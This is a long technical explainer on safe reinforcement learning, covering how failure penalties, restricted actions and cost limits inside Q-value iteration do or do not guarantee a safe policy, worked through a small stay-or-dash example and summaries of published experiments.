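# Putting a safety cost inside Q-value iteration: penalties, restricted actions, capped values and budgets, and when each guarantees a safe policy

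## Rewards, costs and Q-value iteration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training pushes it towards behaviour that collects a lot of reward over time. Engineers use the method in robotics, game playing, power systems and, more recently, the fine-tuning of large language models. Reward alone is often a poor description of the task. A warehouse robot, for example, should be fast but should also avoid driving into people. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm or the use of a scarce resource, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within a limit.

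Many algorithms enforce the limit from outside the value calculation, by adjusting a penalty per unit of cost (a Lagrange multiplier) during training. Others change the Bellman operator, the calculation the agent uses to work out how good each action is, so that the action it rates highest is already safe. The operator is easiest to understand first without a cost.

### The Bellman operator

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

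A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

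The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. The optimal Q-value assumes that the agent follows the best available policy afterwards. An agent with a full table of optimal Q-values can act without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. This is called the greedy policy. It is optimal in an ordinary Markov decision process, where at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state at once.

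The Bellman operator T computes a new table from an old one:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

T replaces each entry with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q-value iteration starts from any table, usually all zeros, and applies T repeatedly. It requires the transition probabilities and rewards, whereas the better-known Q-learning estimates the same update from experience.

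### Stay or dash

A problem with three states shows what can go wrong. In state A the agent has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to A. "Dash" gives a reward of 6 and leads to B. State B has one action, which gives a reward of 6 and leads to F, a failure state that the agent must never enter. F is absorbing, so the agent remains there forever, and it receives no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

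In the first round, every future value is still zero, so each table entry is just the immediate reward. In the second, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and dashing is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. A third round completes the table.

| Round | Stay in A | Dash in A | Only action in B | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 and after | 11.26 | 11.4 | 6 | 0 |

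The greedy policy dashes, and two steps later the agent is in F. The final entry for "stay", 11.26, is the value of staying once and dashing on the next step. Staying forever is worth only 10, which is 1.4 less than dashing, so the algorithm has solved the problem as posed. Under these rewards, F's only disadvantage is that it pays nothing, and two payments of 6 more than make up for that.

### Why the iteration settles

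The table stopped changing after three rounds because the example is tiny. In general, the iteration is guaranteed to converge because T is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two tables shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. The distance between two tables is the largest gap between matching entries.

To prove this, suppose two tables differ by at most D in every entry. Then in any state their highest entries also differ by at most D, since the best action in one table is worth at most D less in the other. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference. The reward is the same in both updates, so it cancels, and the discount multiplies the remaining difference by γ, so the new tables differ by at most γD.

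*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that taking the maximum gives the operator a kink wherever the best action changes, so the matrix algebra that suffices for a fixed policy does not apply.

T therefore leaves exactly one table unchanged, the table of optimal Q-values, and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the largest error is at most γᵏ times the largest error at the start. In stay-or-dash, the largest error starts at 11.4 and falls to 10.26 after one round (exactly nine tenths of the starting error), 4.86 after two and zero after three. Chen and colleagues use this rate to show that reaching an accuracy of ε takes at most 1/(1 − γ) × log(starting error/ε) rounds, regardless of the number of states. For an accuracy of 0.1 in the example, the bound is about 47 rounds, though the iteration took only three.

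Anyone who writes a safety limit into the operator has to check this proof again. Removing actions from the maximum doesn't affect the proof if the same actions are removed for both tables. If the permitted actions depend on the table, a small change in one entry can remove an action and make the highest value jump, and the proof fails. The proof also requires the space of tables to include any limit that the iteration approaches. The same economics survey gives the example of repeatedly halving a number between 0 and 1, with 0 excluded. Each step is a contraction, but the sequence approaches 0, which is outside the space, so there is no fixed point. The space of all real-valued tables meets this requirement, but a method that restricts which tables are admissible might not.

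Convergence has no bearing on safety by itself. In stay-or-dash it guarantees that the agent will learn to dash.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The cost supplies the missing information. It is a non-negative number c(s, a) that the agent incurs alongside the reward. Keeping the cost "within a limit" can mean different things, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven formulations in common use. Three matter most for what follows.

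The most popular is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost function and a limit d to the ordinary model and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a treatment of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Limiting the average is sensible for delays but may not be for injuries.

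An almost-sure constraint is stricter because it requires the total cost to stay within d on every run, apart from events of probability zero. Any policy that meets it also meets the CMDP limit with the same d, since the average of costs that are at most d is also at most d. But a policy can meet the CMDP limit and still violate the almost-sure constraint. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

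They also tested policies trained with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed for CMDPs, on a simulated navigation task with hazards and a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 19, but in the worst tenth of episodes it was 139. These figures come from only three training runs, and the four other algorithms tested on the task exceeded the limit even on average.

The third kind of limit bans the agent from ever entering a failure state. This can be expressed with a safety margin, a function of the state that is negative exactly in the failure states and must never drop below zero. The limit doesn't involve a total cost, so nothing can offset a failure.

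The stay-or-dash example illustrates the differences. Arriving in F has a one-time cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. An agent that dashes immediately reaches F two steps later, at a discounted cost of 0.81. If it stays T times and then dashes, its return is 10 + 1.4 × 0.9ᵀ and its discounted cost is 0.81 × 0.9ᵀ. The cost limit is 0.405, half the discounted cost of dashing immediately.

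| Constraint | Best permitted behaviour | Return | Does the agent reach F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 0.405 | Dash with probability 1/11 on each visit to A | 10.70 | Yes, sooner or later |
| Total cost at most 0.405 on every run | Stay seven times, then dash | 10.67 | Yes, always |
| Never enter F | Stay for ever | 10.00 | No |

In the first two rows, both limits hold and the agent still ends up in F, because discounting shrinks the cost of a late failure. The protection a cost limit gives therefore depends on whether the cost is discounted. Without discounting, a limit of 0.405 on every run would rule out F, while the same limit on the average would allow failure in about 40 per cent of runs.

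Another difficulty with the CMDP row is that the best policy randomises between actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that with M limits, there is an optimal randomised policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. Here there is one limit and one extra action. A greedy policy cannot reproduce this randomisation because it always takes the action with the highest entry. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes the same difficulty for long-run average rewards, where an optimal constrained policy need not be greedy in its own reward values. This restricts any attempt to put a CMDP limit inside the Bellman operator.

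The limit on every run causes a different problem. To stay exactly seven times, the agent has to keep count, but state A does not record how long the agent has been there.

The three constraints are equivalent when the limit is zero and the cost falls only on failure states, but they differ for any positive limit. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero requires zero cost on every run, except for events of probability zero, which is the same requirement as the ban. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for deterministic systems. It defines a controller's discounted risk as γ raised to the time at which the controller fails, and shows that a controller is safe exactly when this risk is zero.

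### States that are already lost

A simple way to ban failure states is to rule out, before each move, the actions that lead into F. This check does not help in stay-or-dash. Dashing from A leads to B, which is not a failure state, so the check allows it. The only action in B leads to F, so failure is then unavoidable. The safety margin does not reveal the danger either, since it is not negative in B. Similarly, a car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

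State B is irrecoverable, meaning that the agent can no longer avoid failure from there. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever, and Massiani and colleagues describe it as the largest safe set. An agent that leaves the kernel will fail within finite time whatever it does next. In the example, the kernel contains only A. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the policy must avoid failure even when an adversary disturbs the agent's movements, so the kernel can be smaller but not larger.

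Looking two steps ahead would save the agent in stay-or-dash, but it would fail if there were five more states in a row between B and F, each with one way out. Any fixed number of steps fails on a long enough chain. In a small, fully known problem, working backwards from F does work. We mark F as lost, then mark every state whose actions all risk leading to a lost state, and repeat until no new state qualifies. Here B is marked in the first pass, and A is never marked because "stay" leads back to A. This is hard to do in large systems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys methods from control theory that compute the same kind of set, and reports that the traditional grid-based versions have been practical only up to about six state dimensions.

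The Bellman operator already passes information backwards from later states to earlier ones, which is how the 6 in B reached the entry for "dash" in the second round. In principle, information about F could be passed back the same way if the update included it. The ordinary update values dashing at 11.4, while staying for ever is worth 10, so the greedy policy dashes. It would stay if the value of dashing fell below 10.

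A cost could enter the formula through the reward, the set of actions that the maximum is taken over, the updated value, or the state description. Each option requires a different inequality between cost and reward, and some protect against only one of the three kinds of violation. The problem is to find which inequality, at which place in the update, makes the greedy policy stay.

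## A failure penalty large enough to outweigh every reward

The simplest approach is to put the safety cost in the reward. The designer chooses a penalty p, subtracts it when the agent arrives in a failure state, and runs ordinary Q-value iteration on the changed rewards. The penalty cancels in the contraction proof just as the reward does, so the iteration still converges to a single Q-table at the same rate. The only open question is how large p must be.

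In the stay-or-dash problem, an agent that dashes arrives in F two steps later, when discounting has reduced the penalty to 0.81p, so dashing is worth 11.4 − 0.81p. Staying forever is still worth 10, so dashing is worse once p exceeds 1.4/0.81, or about 1.73. Staying T times and then dashing is worth 10 + 0.9ᵀ × (1.4 − 0.81p), which also falls below 10 once p exceeds that value. The penalty threshold, meaning the smallest penalty above which every optimal policy is safe, is therefore about 1.73.

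With a penalty of 2, the iteration runs as follows. The agent pays the penalty once, on arrival in F.

| Round | Stay in A | Dash in A | Only action in B | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 4.2 | −2 |
| 3 | 11.26 | 9.78 | 4.2 | −2 |
| 4 | 11.13 | 9.78 | 4.2 | −2 |
| Limit | 10 | 9.78 | 4.2 | −2 |

The penalty moves back through the table one step per round, lowering the entry for B in the second round and the entry for "dash" in the third. If a designer stopped after two rounds, the greedy policy would still dash, so the guarantee holds for the finished table but not for every earlier one.

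### Why comparing single steps is not enough

A penalty larger than any reward the agent can earn in one step can still be too small, because the agent may collect many rewards before it fails, and the delay discounts the penalty. Suppose the path to failure is longer, so that the agent earns 6 for dashing and 6 on each of the next nine steps before it arrives in F. The ten rewards have a discounted value of 39.08. A penalty of 10 is larger than each of them, but it comes ten steps late and subtracts only 3.49. Dashing is still worth 35.59, more than three times as much as staying. The penalty has to reach about 83.4 before staying is better.

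A later failure is harder to deter because the agent collects more reward on its way to F and each step of delay discounts the penalty further. If the agent receives a reward of 6 on each of n steps before failure, the return from dashing is 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 0.9ⁿp, which is below 10 when p > 50/0.9ⁿ − 60.

| Steps paying 6 before failure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 24.7 |
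| 10 | 83.4 |
| 20 | 351 |
| 50 | About 9,640 |

The largest single reward is 6 in every row. With one step, no penalty is necessary because a single reward of 6 is worth less than staying forever. With two steps, a penalty of less than a third of that reward is enough. So a penalty larger than every reward (stepwise dominance) is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Safety requires return-level dominance, which means that every run that ends in failure is worth less, penalty included, than some safe run from the same state.

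The same distinction matters without discounting. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to reach a goal while keeping out of undesirable regions. An ordinary step carries a small penalty, such as 0.1, and a step through an undesirable region carries a multiple of it. They describe this multiple as the number of steps an agent may detour to avoid an undesirable region, and show that it must be at least the number of steps in the longest of the shortest paths the agent might have to take. If that path has 30 steps, the penalties on a clean detour can add up to 3, so the penalty for a single bad step must be at least 3. They multiply again for worse behaviour, so in this example the penalty would be 90 for a step through a region that the agent should avoid above all others, and 2,700 for the worst way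 of ending an episode. Their proof assumes deterministic moves.

### A threshold for any deterministic problem

Stay-or-dash is small enough to compare the two returns by hand. Massiani and colleagues derive a threshold that applies to deterministic problems in general. They begin with a condition that compares states inside the viability kernel with states outside it. In discrete time, it is

r_out + γ · V_out < r_in + γ · V_in

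Here r_out is the highest reward for any action that does not keep the agent in the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for any action that does. V_out is the highest penalised value of any state outside the kernel, and V_in is the lowest value of any state inside it, assuming the agent acts as well as it can without ever failing. Massiani and colleagues call this the zeroth-order condition because it compares values directly, without using their slopes.

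The condition guarantees safety because every run that starts in the kernel and ends in failure has a safe alternative with a higher return. A safe policy could have followed the failing run until its last moment inside the kernel and collected the same rewards. After that moment, the failing run never returns to the kernel, and its remaining return is at most the left-hand side of the inequality, while a safe policy can get at least the right-hand side. So no optimal policy that starts in the kernel can fail.

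In stay-or-dash, the condition is 6 + 0.9 × (6 − 0.9p) < 1 + 0.9 × 10, which gives the exact threshold of 1.73. In larger problems, the condition is stricter than necessary because it compares the best way of leaving the kernel with the worst way of staying in it, even if the two are in different parts of the state space and the agent never has to choose between them.

#### How long can failure take?

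The penalty appears only on the left-hand side, through V_out. Raising p lowers V_out as far as the designer likes, provided the agent cannot postpone failure indefinitely. If it could, it would keep collecting rewards while the discount reduced the penalty to almost nothing. Massiani and colleagues therefore assume that the agent fails within a fixed number of steps, T_f, from any state outside the kernel, whatever it does.

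This assumption always holds in a deterministic problem with finitely many states. If an agent could return to a lost state, it could repeat the loop forever without failing, so the state would not be lost. The number of lost states therefore limits the delay before failure.

The assumption is less secure in continuous systems. In the linear inverted pendulum, a common model of walking robots, a fall from some states is certain but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues consider this a defect of the model. They cite calculations for this model and similar ones in which any robot that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. Their argument is reasonable for walking, but other systems, such as a slowly overheating battery, might take much longer to fail.

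*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) makes a similar assumption for learning from recorded data that contain few violations. Its values measure danger instead of reward, using a signal that ranges from h_min to h_max and equals h_max in unsafe states. If failure follows within H steps from every irrecoverable state, the value of any action there is at least h_min + γᴴ × (h_max − h_min). As H grows, this lower bound approaches h_min, so a long delay before failure can make an irrecoverable state hard to distinguish from a harmless one.

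#### The formula and how to count its steps

Let R be the highest reward available outside the kernel. An agent in a lost state collects at most T_f + 1 such rewards, and the discount reduces the penalty by at most a factor of γ raised to the power T_f. The value of a lost state is therefore at most

R × (1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) − p × γ^T_f

(The reward part presumes that R is not negative. Otherwise an early failure would cut the agent's losses short, and the rewards could add up to more than the bound allows.) Substituting this for V_out in the zeroth-order condition and solving for p gives a sufficient penalty:

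p > [ R × (1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_in ] / γ^T_f

In stay-or-dash, R and r_out are 6, r_in is 1, V_in is 10 and T_f is 1. The formula gives (11.4 + 5.56 − 10)/0.9, or about 7.73. Any penalty above 7.73 is safe, but this value is more than four times the exact threshold of 1.73. The entire difference arises because the "+ 1" in the number of rewards allows for a reward of 6 in F, where the agent earns nothing. In the ten-step version, the formula gives 89.4 instead of 83.4, again a difference of 6.

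T_f is easy to miscount. Massiani and colleagues count from the first state outside the kernel, and in one of their examples, where the unsafe action leads straight to failure, T_f is 0. In stay-or-dash, the first state outside the kernel is B, which is one step from F, so T_f is 1. Counting from A would give T_f = 2 and a penalty of 14.6, which is safe but larger than necessary. Undercounting by one step, with T_f = 0, would lose the guarantee despite the spare reward built into the formula. The formula would then give 1.56, and an agent facing a penalty of 1.6 would still dash, because dashing would be worth 10.10.

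#### Why a larger penalty does no harm

Above the threshold, an optimal policy that starts inside the kernel never fails, so it never pays the penalty. The value of each state in the kernel is then the return of the best safe policy, and p has no influence on it. Raising p further lowers only the values of lost states and of actions that lead to them:

| Penalty | Stay in A | Dash in A | Only action in B | Greedy action in A |
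|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.26 | 11.4 | 6 | Dash |
| 1 | 10.53 | 10.59 | 5.1 | Dash |
| 2 | 10 | 9.78 | 4.2 | Stay |
| 7.73 | 10 | 5.14 | −0.96 | Stay |
| 100 | 10 | −69.6 | −84 | Stay |

A designer who doesn't know the threshold can therefore set the penalty far above it and still get the best safe policy, provided the Q-values are stored in an exact table and the permitted risk is zero. With neural networks, very large penalties cause numerical trouble, as discussed below under neural approximation. If the risk limit is positive, a penalty may leave unsafe policies tied with safe ones, as the comparison with Lagrangian methods will show.

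If a larger penalty is never worse, one could let it grow without limit. *The Weakest Link* (2026) does this in a proof about training language models to reason under a worst-case cost limit. As the penalty goes to infinity, any policy with a finite expected return must have probability zero of incurring it. The argument requires at least one policy that meets the limit and has a finite return. If every policy's worst-case cost exceeds the limit, they all have a value of minus infinity, so the values cannot rank them. An infinite penalty also poses a problem for value iteration, because the contraction proof measures the distance between tables of real numbers, and minus infinity is not a real number. A finite threshold for the penalty avoids this problem.

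#### What makes the threshold large

Massiani and colleagues computed penalty thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They divided its height and speed into a grid of 401 by 301 points and used a discount factor of 0.6. When the reward was 1 at the desired resting point and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough, because no lost state gave any reward.

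A second reward function gave 1 for being near the right height at any speed. This also rewarded the satellite in states where it was moving too fast to recover, and the necessary failure penalty rose to 111. A third subtracted reward for moving fast and for using the thruster, which greatly reduced the reward for some safe manoeuvres, and the necessary failure penalty was 136. An engineer might write either function to speed up learning, but both raised the necessary penalty to more than a hundred times the size of an ordinary reward.

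The required penalty also depends on the discount factor. In the ten-step version of stay-or-dash, a short-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.5 needs a penalty of about 10,200. At 0.99 the agent needs none, because staying forever is worth 100 and the ten rewards from dashing are worth only 57.4. But a longer horizon does not always lower the required penalty. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses reward until it has driven to the far end, and gains reward while falling off. As its horizon lengthens, the required penalty first falls and then rises, because the robot gives more weight to the losses on the way to safety.

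They also suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable, instead of failure itself. In the ten-step version, this penalty would need to be only 32.3, compared with 83.4 on F. But the designer would have to know that failure is unavoidable from that state.

### Charging the agent at every step after failure

The threshold above depends on V_in, the lowest value of any state in the kernel, which the designer rarely knows before solving the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a bound that needs only the lowest reward, the highest reward and a time horizon. In the paper's formulation, the agent stays in the failure state forever and receives a penalty of C at every step there.

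Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure at most H steps later. Until then the agent earns at most r_max per step, and afterwards it loses C per step. Its return is at most

[ r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

A safe agent earns at least r_min at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

In stay-or-dash, r_max is 6, r_min is 1 and H is 2, so C must exceed 5/0.81 − 6, or about 0.173 per step. The agent incurs this penalty at every step forever, which at this discount factor makes the total ten times as large. This total equals the one-off penalty of 1.73, so the bound is exact here. In the ten-step version, the bound is 8.34 per step, which corresponds to the one-off penalty of 83.4.

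The bound is exact in this example only because dashing earns the highest reward at every step before failure and staying earns the lowest reward at every step. Suppose we add a third action in A, "wait", which gives zero reward and returns the agent to A. An optimal agent would never use it, so the true threshold doesn't change. But r_min drops to 0 and the bound rises to 1.41 per step, equivalent to a one-off penalty of 14.1. The formula of Massiani and colleagues also rises, but only from 7.73 to 8.96, because V_in is still 10. The bound is easier to calculate because it replaces the value of safe behaviour with the worst possible reward at every step, but in this case that makes it about eight times too high.

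The correct H is one more than the horizon as Thomas and colleagues define it, which is the number of steps within which an irrecoverable state leads to failure. By that definition, the horizon in stay-or-dash is 1, since B is one step from F. Their proof, however, counts from the state in which the agent takes the unsafe action, and A is two steps from F. With H = 1, the bound is −0.44, which would mean that no penalty is necessary, but an agent without a penalty dashes. The slip has little practical effect if the designer chooses a generous horizon, as Thomas and colleagues recommend.

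#### Working with an uncertain model

Thomas and colleagues focus mainly on agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look a few steps ahead. Their motivating example is a car approaching a pedestrian. The agent only has to look as far ahead as the car's braking time, because it can then still stop.

A learned model is never exact, so their theory uses one that predicts a set of possible next states. They replace the expected value in the Bellman operator with the worst case over this set:

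(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over predicted s′ of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

They call this the Bellmin operator. It is still a contraction, because taking a minimum, like taking a maximum, cannot increase the largest difference between two tables. If the predicted set always includes the true next state, the values it converges to are never higher than the true ones. Unsafe actions have true values below r_min/(1 − γ), so their worst-case values are also below that level. The greedy action is therefore safe in any state where at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more.

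The guarantee fails if no action's value reaches that level. In stay-or-dash the level is 10. Suppose C is 0.2 and the model is unsure whether staying leads back to A or to B, but is certain that dashing leads to B. The worst-case value of staying is 1 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 4.78 and dashing is worth 9.78, so the greedy policy dashes. A larger penalty does not help, because both worst cases lead to B and both values fall by the same amount. The agent needs a better model of the safe action.

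#### Experiments with simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization on these ideas. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, uses them to simulate ten-step runs from states the agent has visited, and learns Q-values from both real and simulated experience. It recalculates C from the bound, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. With their discount factor of 0.99 and horizon of 10, C would have to exceed only 0.106 per step for rewards between 0 and 1.

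Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Robots in these simulations usually receive a bonus for every step they stay upright. They removed this bonus because it would have given the agent a hidden incentive to be safe.

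Averaged over five runs per task, the algorithm earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four safe learning methods that do not use a model, with a fraction of their violations during training. Part of this advantage may come from the model, since agents that learn from imagined experience need fewer real attempts. The same algorithm without a penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations, which is better evidence of the penalty's own effect. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower progress.

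Violations still occurred during training, which the theory does not rule out. The penalty makes the optimal policy safe, but an agent that is still learning has not yet found that policy. The algorithm also departs from the theory by averaging its networks' predictions, because taking the worst case had made the agent too cautious to explore.

Another departure is that the algorithm's policy is random. The algorithm learns it with soft actor-critic, a widely used method that adds a bonus for varied behaviour, so every action has some probability, including unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the results of Massiani and colleagues to such policies and finds that a finite penalty achieves less. For any tolerance δ, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy "δ-safe", the paper's term for a weaker property than never leaving the viability kernel. A large enough penalty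 also brings the policy as close as the designer likes to the best one that stays in the kernel.

### Safety rewards learned from demonstrations

All of these thresholds assume that the designer can specify which states are failures. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, drop this assumption. Their agent observes the task reward but not the cost, and it has to infer what is safe from recordings of people performing the task safely. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, gives the agent the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and replaces it with a zero or negative safety reward in all other states.

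Papadopoulos and Vouros assume that the safety reward never exceeds the task reward. A similar step-by-step inequality failed in the ten-step example, but this one is more likely to work. The agent in that example earned 6 at every step on its way to failure, while SafeQIL gives no reward for those steps once the agent has left familiar states. In the original stay-or-dash problem, if the recordings showed an agent that always stays, SafeQIL would remove the reward of 6 in B. Dashing would then be worth at most 6, and the agent would stay without any further penalty.

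According to the paper's theorem, actions outside the demonstrations have Q-values no higher than those of comparable demonstrated actions. Besides the stepwise inequality, the proof requires that every state has a definite label, safe or unsafe, and that no policy earns more than the demonstrator from a demonstrated state. The second condition does not follow from the stepwise inequality and is asserted without justification.

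The greedy policy can be unsafe even when the stepwise assumption holds. In a modified stay-or-dash, dashing earns a reward of 12 instead of 6, and the safety reward is −0.1 at every step in B and F. This is lower than every task reward, so the assumption holds, and the labels are correct. But the agent receives the full 12 for dashing because it is still in A, a safe state. Dashing is therefore worth 12 − 0.9 = 11.1, while staying is worth 10, so the greedy policy leaves the kernel. Preventing this requires a safety reward below −0.22 per step, a threshold found by comparing returns.

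The practical algorithm does not meet the first requirement either. It uses a neural network to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations, and Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the inequality may fail when labels are probabilistic. They therefore add a term to the training objective that encourages the inequality but does not guarantee it. The term pushes down the Q-value of an unfamiliar state when that value exceeds an estimate taken from a similar demonstrated state.

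The SafeQIL experiments used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards, with 40 human demonstrations per task and three training runs. The table compares SafeQIL with soft actor-critic, which ignores safety, and with VICRL, a method for inferring the hidden constraints explicitly. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the average cost.

| Task | Soft actor-critic | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human demonstrator |
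|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with soft actor-critic, but never to zero, even though the demonstrators had no violations. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, but earned much lower rewards in the two car tasks. Soft actor-critic earned more reward than the human demonstrators in three tasks, which casts doubt on the assumption that demonstrators are hard to beat. However, it may have earned much of that reward in states that SafeQIL would treat as unsafe.

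With two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, the balance between reward and cost generally got worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute this to the demonstrator's habits changing between recording sessions.

They also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on the goal-reaching task. Without the term that pushes Q-values below the demonstrated ones, the average cost was 29.0, slightly below the full algorithm's 34.2, but it varied far more between runs. Without the update that applies the safety reward in unfamiliar states, the average cost rose to 45.0, the highest of any variant. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the safety reward did more to reduce the average cost than the term meant to enforce the theorem's inequality.

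## Penalties when failure is a matter of probability

The thresholds for deterministic problems are based on comparing a run that ends in failure with a safe run that never incurs the penalty. When every action carries some risk, even the safest policy sometimes incurs the penalty. The agent is then deterred from a riskier action only by the added probability of incurring it, which can be tiny.

Suppose a delivery robot makes a single trip by one of two routes. The quiet route gives a reward of 1 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. The busy route gives a reward of 2 and ends in a crash with probability 0.02. With a penalty of M for crashing, the expected values are 1 − 0.01M and 2 − 0.02M, so the quiet route is better only if M exceeds 100. Now suppose the busy route's crash probability is 0.011. Its reward is still higher by 1, but its crash probability is higher by only 0.001, so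 M has to exceed 1,000. The penalty needed to deter the robot from the busy route is ten times larger, even though that route is now safer.

In general, the safer of two options is better when

M > (extra reward of the riskier option)/(extra failure probability of the riskier option)

The denominator can be as small as we like. With a crash probability of 0.010001 on the busy route, the threshold is a million. So any penalty a designer fixes in advance is too small for some problem.

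A lower bound on differences in risk would restore a common threshold. Suppose that whenever two policies differ in failure probability, they differ by at least δ, and that their returns without the penalty differ by at most W. A policy that is riskier than necessary then gains at most W and loses at least δM, so any penalty above W/δ makes every optimal policy as safe as possible. In a deterministic problem without discounting, a policy either fails or doesn't, so δ is 1. Any single problem with finitely many states and actions also has some positive δ, because it has finitely many deterministic policies to compare. But δ can differ between problems, and the designer rarely knows it.

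Stay-or-dash shows the same effect over many steps. Suppose "stay" still gives a reward of 1 but sends the agent to B with probability q and back to A otherwise. Comparing the discounted returns of always staying and of dashing gives a penalty threshold of (0.14 + 4.86q)/(0.081 × (1 − q)).

| Chance that staying leads to B | Penalty threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 | 2.35 |
| 0.1 | 8.59 |
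| 0.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.9 | 557 |
| 0.99 | 6,113 |

The rewards are the same in every row. At q = 1 both actions lead to B and dashing gives 5 more reward, so no penalty can make the agent stay, and there would be no reason to make it stay.

In this example, if q is positive, an agent that always stays will eventually slip into B, so it fails with probability 1, just like an agent that dashes. Only discounting distinguishes the two, by giving less weight to a later failure. Minimising the probability of ever failing is useful only if the agent has some chance of finishing safely.

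### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL* (Reward-Only Safe Reinforcement Learning), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks in which every episode ends in either a safe terminal state, such as a goal, or an unsafe one. The theory uses no discounting and considers only "proper" policies, which are certain to reach a terminal state eventually. A policy counts as safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state, even if that minimum is above zero.

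The Minmax penalty is meant to be the mildest penalty that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are. It is a negative reward that replaces the ordinary reward for entering an unsafe state:

Minmax penalty = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and proper policies. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across starting states, in the probability of finishing safely, and C is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs.

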